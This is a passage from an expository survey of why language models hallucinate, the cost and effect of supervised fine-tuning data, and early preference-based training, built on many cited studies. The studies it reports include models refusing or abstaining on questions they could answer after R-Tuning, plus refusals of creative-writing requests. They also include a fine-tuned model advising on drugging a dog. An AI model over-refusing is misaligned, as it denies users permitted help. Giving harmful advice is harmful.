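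The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring. It doesn't show that models would hallucinate less if leaderboards adopted the new rules, since that would depend on how developers responded. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers, so a model that abstains when it should under stated rules might still guess in ordinary conversations.

### Errors about facts the model knows

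A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that frequent associations in the training text can override what a prompt requires. One example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be at the car wash, but many models recommend walking, presumably because text usually connects short distances with walking.

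In their theory, the odds of the tempting answer against the right one depend on two ratios:

odds ≈ (frequency of the tempting association / frequency of the right one) × (confidence in the tempting answer / confidence in the right one)

The first ratio compares how often the associations occur in the training text, and the second compares how strongly each one leads to its own answer. This resembles the Bayesian calculation for few-shot prompts, with the frequencies as priors. But the theory depends heavily on the assumption that the prompt gives the model no evidence for choosing between the two associations. A model that properly used the prompt could overcome a large difference in frequency.

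Their main experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. In each question, the model had to choose between the two using a description that broadly fitted both and one fact that ruled one out. They asked separately about the facts needed to decide. The table gives the results for models with little or no extended reasoning.

| Model | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when it knew both facts | Share of errors made despite knowing both facts |
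|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

In more than half of its errors, each model could answer both factual questions when asked them separately. Gemini's last figure is high partly because it answered both factual questions correctly in 97% of cases. Gemini had also helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, error rates fell to between 0% and 3.4%. More reasoning usually reduced errors too, lowering Claude's error rate to 6.2%.

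These results are good evidence that models sometimes fail to use what they know. The evidence that frequency is the cause is weaker, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the associations that matter are more specific, such as the one between a person and an award, but they could not inspect the training data to count them. Their questions also forced a choice between two names, so the results provide little evidence about when models abstain.

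### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers regard hallucination as unavoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on at least one possible input. They count any mismatch between a model's output and a computable true answer as a hallucination. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes hallucination to the transformer design itself.

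This disagreement is partly about definitions. If a question has a true answer, Xu and colleagues would presumably count "I don't know" as a mismatch, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response. No model can answer every question, but a model can decline to answer when its uncertainty is high. That requires some estimate of its own uncertainty, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models have one, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The theorems about base models apply to any model that learns to match the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer.

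### Current hallucination rates

Invented references were one of the most familiar hallucinations of early chatbots, but they have become rare. Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, published on the Russian news site TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses change over time. In the study, the newest models almost never cited works that don't exist. Nearly half of the weaknesses studied had faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.

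Language models still give many false answers to difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing company, covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with no penalty for abstaining. Most benchmarks lack this penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

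Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures imply a rate of more than half, so when it couldn't answer correctly, it still guessed more often than not. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, so a model can avoid false answers without much knowledge if it abstains often enough.

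## What written answers teach a model and what they cost

When a prompt isn't enough, developers can change the model itself through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The mathematics is almost the same as in the original training, but someone has to write the answers the model trains on.

### The same loss on new text

SFT has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts like those that users will probably send.
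2. A labeller writes a good answer to each prompt.
3. The training program joins each prompt to its answer and checks how much probability the model gives to each token of the answer.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, as in the original training, and usually goes through the whole set a few times.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is:

−log π(y | x) = −Σ log π(next answer token | x and the answer so far)

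Here π is the probability that the model gives. Dividing by the number of answer tokens turns the sum into an average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the loss from the original training, but counting only the answer tokens. The prompt still affects every prediction, but the model isn't trained to write prompts. Meta also counted only the answer tokens when training its Llama 2 chat models, and went through the data twice, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

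Suppose a labeller's answer to the moon-landing request begins "Three astronauts flew to the Moon". The base model gives "Three" a probability of 1%, because it predicts another request. It gives "astronauts" 30%, "flew" 20% and each of the last three tokens 95%. The errors add up to 7.57, an average of 1.26 per token, and "Three" accounts for 61% of the total. Much of what the model has to learn here is to start answering. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues likewise found that base and post-trained models differ most near the start of an answer.

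A lower loss does not always mean better answers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that as training went on, the model got worse at predicting unseen answers from Stack Exchange, but the answers it wrote got better. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reported something similar for GPT-3 fine-tuned to answer questions using a web browser. One likely reason is that a question has many good answers, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the one the labeller wrote. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose by hand which version of their model to keep, using 50 test prompts.

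### Where the labour goes

The developer first has to find people who can write well. Meta gave applicants four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the next two, applicants ranked and graded answers, and they passed only if they mostly agreed with Meta's judgements. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff marked each one.

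OpenAI gave applicants to work on WebGPT a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. It ended up with 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. Five of them produced about half of the data.

Labellers also need instructions. Meta asked them for informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless answers, and told them to put harmlessness first when these aims conflicted. OpenAI supplied a video and a detailed document, and built a special browser so that labellers would see the same information as the model.

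Many answers require research before the writing can start. For WebGPT, a labeller searched the web, saved passages from useful pages and wrote an answer that cited them. This took about 15 minutes on average, so the roughly 6,200 demonstrations took about 1,550 hours. Comparing two answers took about 10 minutes, not much less than writing one, because labellers had to check the claims in both answers against their references.

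Someone then has to review the answers. At Meta, content managers approved only those that followed the instructions, fitted the earlier conversation and contained no writing errors. They corrected small problems themselves and, when an answer needed major changes, sent it back with written feedback.

The prompts also have to cover enough kinds of request, but people seem to find prompts much easier to write than answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which volunteers could choose their tasks. So many chose to write prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts would get replies. Of the 66,497 conversations in the final dataset, 52,159 were single prompts still waiting in the lottery. Writing the assistant's replies took more effort and often some research, so the organisers awarded extra points for it.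 Many volunteers still said they enjoyed it most.

### A worked cost example

The cost of one answer is the writer's time plus the average cost of review. The table shows this cost for two invented projects. The 15 minutes for a general request comes from WebGPT, and all the other figures are assumptions.

| | General requests | Expert requests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time | 15 minutes | 90 minutes |
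| Writer's pay | $24 an hour | $100 an hour |
| Writing cost per answer | $6.00 | $150 |
| Share of answers reviewed | 50% | 100% |
| Time and pay for each review | 6 minutes at $30 an hour | 30 minutes at $120 an hour |
| Average review cost per answer | $1.50 | $60 |
| **Total per answer** | **$7.50** | **$210** |
| **Total for 10,000 prompts** | **$75,000** | **$2.1 million** |

The expert answers cost 28 times as much as the general ones. They take 20,000 hours, or about ten experts working full time for a year. If reviewers reject a tenth of all answers, the cost per usable answer rises to $8.33 for general requests and $233 for expert ones.

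Recruitment adds to the cost. If 150 people each spend three paid hours on tests for 50 general writing jobs, the tests cost $10,800, or 14% of the general budget. Expert projects also have to recruit separately for each field, since a tax lawyer can't write or review answers about heart disease.

For a large AI company, $75,000 is a trivial sum, and even $2.1 million is affordable. Written answers become a serious expense when a model needs a lot of them in many specialised fields.

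### Who writes the answers

The cheapest method is to reuse existing labels. Google's FLAN and BigScience's T0, both from 2021, used datasets that researchers had built for tasks such as translation or sorting reviews. Templates turned each item into an instruction with an answer. For example, the template "Is this hotel review positive or negative?" turns 10,000 labelled reviews into 10,000 training examples, and someone only has to write one sentence. Zhou and colleagues note that later instruction datasets contained millions of examples.

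These datasets reflect what researchers wanted to test, which is not necessarily what users ask for. Meta began with public instruction data for Llama 2 but found that much of the data from outside sources lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. It replaced millions of these examples with far fewer written for the purpose, and its results improved notably.

Volunteers can write answers for no pay. More than 13,500 volunteers produced most of OpenAssistant's 161,443 messages. The messages span 35 languages, and 69,614 of them are assistant replies. The organisers had less control over who took part than they would have had with paid writers. Most messages were in English or Spanish, a small number of people wrote a large share of them, and some volunteers may have used automated tools.

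A company can also ask its own staff to write training data. The software company Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries and creative prose for its Dolly 2.0 model, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Employees wrote about 15,000 pairs of requests and responses. Willison points out in *Free Dolly* that other instruction-trained models had used data derived from GPT-3, while people wrote Dolly's data and Databricks released it under an open licence.

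Meta paid outside companies for written answers and stopped after collecting 27,540. Data from different companies produced markedly different models. Meta's staff also compared 180 of the human answers with the fine-tuned model's and were surprised to find that the model's were often about as good. They took this as a reason to spend more of the labelling budget on comparisons, and eventually collected more than a million.

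At the general rate in the cost example, these projects would have cost:

| Project | Writers | Answers | Cost at $7.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 69,614 | $522,000 |
| Dolly 2.0 | Employees | 15,000 | $113,000 |
| Llama 2 | Paid suppliers | 27,540 | $207,000 |

The real costs were probably quite different. OpenAssistant paid no wages for the writing, while an hour of a software company's staff time usually costs far more than $24.

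### The case for a thousand examples

Two months before Meta released Llama 2, Zhou and colleagues, most of them also at Meta, argued that about a thousand carefully chosen examples could be enough for post-training. They based this on what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. If post-training mostly teaches a model what style to use, it should not need many examples.

To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites: 400 popular answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from Reddit. Another 50 came from an existing instruction dataset, and the researchers wrote the remaining 200 answers themselves. The prompts varied, but the answers all had a similar style.

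Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. In 43% of cases they rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's, and in the other 57% they preferred GPT-4's. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 58% of the time against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

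Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model on different sets of data and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. The varied questions on Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no clear difference.

None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns, though, and LIMA failed to follow the request within three turns in six of ten test conversations. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. So a few examples can be very effective, but only if somebody knows what kind is missing.

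LIMA was also weak on safety. Its training data had only 13 examples of how to respond to harmful or toxic requests, and it responded safely to just 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. When someone described a plan to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a medicine.

LIMA is good evidence that a model can learn the general manner of an assistant from about a thousand examples. But even though the researchers wrote only a fifth of the answers themselves, they described the mental effort involved as significant and hard to scale up.

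### Style saturates before skill

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, following instructions or answering questions that need several steps. Scores followed a power law:

score ∝ D^(1/b)

D is the number of examples, and b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6, so a model that scored 30% after 1,000 examples would score about 48% after 10,000. Each further gain takes many more examples than the last.

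They then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

In another experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems of the same kind, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. A judge can evidently prefer a conversational style even when the answer is wrong. This casts some doubt on LIMA's own results, though those came mainly from people judging answers to open-ended requests. The researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and benefits when customers want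 more of it, but later studies have reported similar patterns.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how long a program must be to bring a model to a given score, and they think the two sides are partly answering different questions. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. The hypothesis may therefore be about right for good scores but wrong for the best ones.

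### How gains grow with the number of examples

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the number of examples needed varies greatly with the task. In *SFT-TA* (2025), models learned to identify the themes in a collection of texts, and the gains levelled off after about 300 examples. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a model learned to fix software problems. The share it solved rose from 6.2% with no examples to 57.8% with 60,000, and the gains began to level off only after 48,000.

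Some results had not levelled off. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the score rose from 13.7 for the untrained model to 20.2 with 1,000 examples and 22.8 with 9,625. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that performance kept improving up to 500,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. In both studies, a program or another model produced the examples, so the results show how many examples can be useful but not whether people would be willing to write that many.

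Scores don't always rise smoothly as examples are added. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a test on images of physical fields, a model scored 4.1 after 900 examples but 45.9 after 2,250. A developer who stopped at 900 might have concluded that SFT didn't work. Doubling the examples to 4,500 added less than two points overall. The score on tasks in the training data rose from 52.6 to 58.2, but on other tasks it fell from 25.8 to 16.2.

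*EvoLM* (2025) found much the same with 50,000 to 400,000 examples. Performance kept rising, with diminishing returns, on the kinds of task in the training data, but it fluctuated and sometimes fell on other kinds. More answers of the same kind therefore can't replace answers to new kinds of request, which a developer has to pay for separately.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that adding new prompts and adding more answers to existing prompts both helped in mathematics and coding. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1,000 fine-tuned models. It found that a base model's existing ability to predict the training text was often a better guide to how much the text would help than the text's similarity to the test.

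Other kinds of training may reduce the number of written answers a model needs. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a few examples were enough to teach a one-billion-parameter model the format of an answer, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. *EvoLM* found that reinforcement learning added less when the model had already trained on more examples, so the two methods seem to teach some of the same things.

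Without such substitutes, the cost depends mostly on what the model has to learn. At the rates in the cost example, 1,000 general answers that teach an assistant's style would cost $7,500. The software model's gains began to flatten at 48,000 answers, and paying experts to write that many would cost about $10 million for that one skill.

### The unpaid cost of the original text

Developers of large models spend much more than this on human data overall. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. These figures don't separate spending on written answers from spending on other labels.

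The text that base models learn from would cost far more if developers had to pay people to write it. The answers that Zhou and colleagues wrote themselves averaged 334 tokens. At $7.50 per 334 tokens, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $340 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, made such estimates for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at wages they call highly conservative, paying people to write the training text from scratch would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. They argue that the people who produced the text deserve compensation. But the cost of rewriting a text differs from its value to a developer, and nobody would commission trillions of tokens at these prices. Developers could use so much text only because people had already written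 it for other reasons.

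## Why copying human answers can teach a model to guess

An answer can be accurate, well written and still a bad training example for a particular model. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, explained in a 2023 lecture that labellers write what they know, and SFT trains the model to write the same things whether or not it has any basis for them.

### One question, two kinds of mismatch

The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported an example from the lecture. A training set contains the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer "Solo". This example teaches the model to recall a fact if it learned about the film from its original training text, and to guess if it didn't. The opposite problem arises when the model has learned about the film but the labeller doesn't know it and writes "I don't know".

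| | Model knows the film | Model doesn't know the film |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeller writes "Solo"** | Model learns to recall facts | Model learns to make up an answer |
| **Labeller writes "I don't know"** | Model learns to withhold facts | Model learns to abstain when it should |

Which column applies depends on the model, and the labeller can't see which one it is. "Solo" is a bad target for a model whose training text ends in 2016 but probably a good one for a model from 2026.

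Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The labellers answer 90 and write "I don't know" for the other 10, and their gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. A model that imitates them perfectly on similar questions will abstain 10% of the time, whether or not it has learned the answer. Out of 100 questions, it will withhold 6 answers it has learned and guess at 36 it hasn't. Better-informed labellers make the model guess more. If they look everything up and answer all 100 questions, the model will guess at all 40 answers it hasn't learned.

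Leo Gao had described the same problem two years earlier in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Let h be something that the labeller knows and the model doesn't. A perfect imitator gives a text x this probability:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h)

Sampling from P(x) amounts to guessing h and then writing what a labeller who knew h would write. If the model gives the correct title, "Solo", a probability of 40% and two wrong titles 35% and 25%, it will name a wrong film 60% of the time. It will word the wrong answers as confidently as the right one, so a reader can't tell from the wording that it is guessing.

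Goldberg (2023), in an essay based on Schulman's lecture, describes two possible effects of SFT on a fact the model doesn't know. The model may memorise that one answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful, or it may learn more generally to make things up. Goldberg concludes that truthful answers require reinforcement learning.

### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested what Google's PaLM 2-S base model knew. They gave it each question with ten different few-shot prompts, and for each prompt they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. If all 170 answers were wrong, they counted the fact as unknown.

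They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them made hardly any difference. With more training, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned:

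accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation. For a set with equal numbers of known and unknown examples, it predicts that learning all the unknown facts will lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

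Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category of fact at a time:

| How often the base model's most probable answer was right | All test questions, at peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, at peak | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Never, even in random samples | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

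Memorising unknown facts was therefore harmful, as Goldberg had expected. The best training examples were those the model got right only some of the time, not the ones it knew best.

Fifty passes is far more than the two Meta used for Llama 2, though. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but Gekhman and colleagues note that this may be harder when a model trains on many tasks and its performance on them peaks at different times.

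### Guesses that follow the unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model learns one "blind guess" during fine-tuning and uses it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. This guess is the set of probabilities that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on different sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, half the time each. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's answers approached an even spread, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

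A second experiment used trivia questions and three sets of labels:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

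The third set resembles answers from labellers whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. Abstentions added to the data therefore have to be attached to questions the model can't answer.

Reinforcement learning didn't automatically prevent guessing either. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0.

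### Guessing and forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues thought their model had probably learned to answer without grounds. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues point to another cause. They repeated the experiment on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tracked facts the models already knew. In the smallest model, accuracy on these facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned facts it had not known. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

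To find the cause, they taught the model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, names that were part realistic and part code had an effect between the two. A habit of groundless answering should do equal damage with either kind of name, so new facts apparently overwrite old ones that the network represents similarly.

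This is good evidence about forgetting. It suggests that much of the damage Gekhman and colleagues measured was forgetting, since accuracy on well-known facts fell so far. But it doesn't refute Schulman, who was talking about questions the model could never answer. Kang and colleagues' results are more relevant to those questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and colleagues, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

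Forgetting also has a fairly simple remedy. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the probabilities of an earlier version of the model. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. Forgetting was fairly mild on realistic data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points below the base model's with ordinary SFT and 3.1 points above it with the penalty.

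### Matching the answers to the model's knowledge

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between real human answers and what a model knows. They took 3,468 English examples from OpenAssistant and split each answer into separate claims. A stronger model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model, Qwen3 4B, answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if the model's answers supported it often enough and seldom contradicted it. About 79% of the volunteers' factual claims passed, so this small model did not know roughly a fifth of them.

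The stronger model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced them with a refusal when too little remained. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on both versions and asked for 500 short biographies:

| Training answers | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Supported share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

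By these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell by half. Much of the improvement came from refusing to answer. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

Another experiment kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and varied the share of known claims in the other answers. When all the claims were known, the model refused to write 214 biographies, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. When half were known, it refused only 13, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. When none were known, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. So the model seems to have learned from the known claims when to refuse, but only when there were few or no unknown claims to obscure the difference. The answers also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained, and the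 experiment used only one model.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps the unknown facts but gives them less weight. The base model answers each training question five times, and the example's weight in the loss is (5s + 1)/6, where s is the share of right answers. A fact that the model never gets right counts a sixth as much as one it always gets right, and its training answer ends with a special "I don't know" marker. On science questions, the trained model put this marker on 3.7% of its correct answers, compared with 44.4% for R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts facts only into known and unknown. On medical questions, where the base model knew much less, the model trained with the new method still marked 21.6% of its correct answers.

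*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for an already post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| SFT on correct answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
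| Reinforcement learning, reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

SFT on correct answers stopped the model from abstaining at all, as Schulman's argument predicts, but rewarding only right answers had the same effect. R-Tuning made the model much too cautious. On a multiple-choice science test, it abstained on 87.8% of the questions, although the same model had answered 81.7% correctly with only a prompt. KARL has the model write several answers to each question during training. It penalises abstaining if any answer is right and rewards abstaining if none is, so the questions on which abstaining is rewarded change as the model learns.

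Some errors may be hard to prevent with any fixed set of refusals. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that, after refusal training, the model refused only 33% of the time for one kind of hallucination. The internal activations behind these errors varied too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern.

### Good answers without bad ones

A demonstration shows the model one good answer and no bad ones. The loss lowers the probability of every other answer, whether or not it is wrong. Suppose a labeller writes "The film came out in 2018", and after "in" the model gives "2018" a probability of 0.5, "May" 0.3 and "2016" 0.1. The network turns scores into probabilities, and a training step lowers the score of each alternative in proportion to its current probability. It therefore lowers the score of "May" three times as much as that of "2016", although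 "May 2018" would be correct and "2016" is false.

Goldberg gives a more general argument from learning theory. A careless teacher who shows only correct examples can leave a learner with the wrong rule. If the rule is "even numbers" and the learner has settled on "all whole numbers", no further even number will correct the mistake, but learning that 7 is wrong will correct it immediately.

Goldberg offers no experiment on this point and considers the knowledge mismatch more important. A large language model's original training also strongly favors some rules over others, so the rule it follows rarely depends on a handful of examples alone. Adding good examples can often fix a bad habit, as it did with LIMA's follow-up replies, but only once someone has noticed the habit. The lack of bad examples is probably most serious for factual errors, where a right answer and a wrong one may differ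 by a single name or date.

### Continuing from a mistake

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the labeller's preceding words. When it answers a user, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes, and the demonstrations contain no examples of this.

Suppose each token has a small probability ε of being a mistake that puts the answer off course, and the model never recovers. In an answer of T tokens, the average number of tokens that are off course is:

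Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], for t from 1 to T, or roughly εT²/2 when εT is small

If ε is 0.001, a 500-token answer has about 107 tokens off course on average, and a 1,000-token answer has about 368. If the model recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.

Large models are somewhere between these extremes. In his lecture, Schulman described continuing an earlier mistake as one of the main kinds of hallucination. For instance, a model that has named the wrong film may well go on to describe that film's plot. But the original training text contains plenty of errors and corrections, so the model's situation after a mistake isn't completely unfamiliar. *SWE-Master* also reports large gains from SFT on software problems, which would be unlikely if every mistake in a long series of steps made the whole attempt fail. The quadratic growth is better seen as a worst case than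 as a forecast.

Schulman suggested including examples in which the assistant admits an error. The training program can leave the error out of the loss, as it does with the prompt, so the model learns only the correction. The labeller still has to guess which mistakes the model will make, unless the examples start from the model's own drafts.

### A fault of the data or of SFT

One reply to all these objections is that the problem is poor choice of data, not SFT itself. The experiments largely support this reply for the knowledge mismatch. When Kang and colleagues changed only the labels, the model abstained on unfamiliar questions. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". At the best stopping point in training, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%,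 while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

Better data can rival later stages of training. After its developers' SFT, OLMo 3 7B refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After preference-based training, it refused 200, and 45.7% of its claims were supported. Becker and colleagues' version, which used only SFT on rewritten answers, refused 120, and 47.3% of its claims were supported. The developers' final model did better on this test, at 51.8%, but worse on a broader one. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew.

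Goldberg's claim that truthfulness requires reinforcement learning is therefore too strong. But each of these remedies requires testing the model, which a labeller working alone can't do. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions, and each new base model needs new tests because it has learned different facts. The evidence also comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models have learned more facts, so ordinary answers should contain fewer that are new to them. But the specialist answers that developers now pay experts to write may contain many.

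## How comparisons become a training signal

A labeller who writes an answer has to guess what the model knows and where it goes wrong, whereas one who compares two of the model's own answers can see some of its mistakes. If one answer correctly names the film about Han Solo and the other invents a title, the labeller's choice supplies both a good example and a bad one.

### The case for judging answers

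Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on post-training, considers this a core reason why preference data works so well. It also lets labellers teach things they couldn't do themselves. For example, someone who can't write a good sonnet may still know which of two is better.

Lambert also explains that the two answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in their typical faults and a choice between other models' answers may correct faults that this one doesn't have. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other. Even if both are wrong, the model can still learn from the choice of the less wrong one, whereas a demonstration that contains an error teaches the model that error.

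The drawback is that the label doesn't record why the labeller preferred an answer, which may have been for its facts, its tone or its length. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, describes this as a general trade-off, in which simple kinds of feedback are easier to collect but contain less information.

### From backflips to summaries

The method first worked with large neural networks on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Each choice took 3 to 5 seconds. One network learned to score clips so that the scores predicted people's choices, and a second network, which controlled the robot, learned to raise that score.

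A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. A backflip would have been hard to demonstrate with such a body, and a good one hard to define in a formula. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score in the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but the network never got past the first level of Q*bert.

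Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for their experiments would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They asked people for comparisons instead of scores because the comparisons were more consistent.

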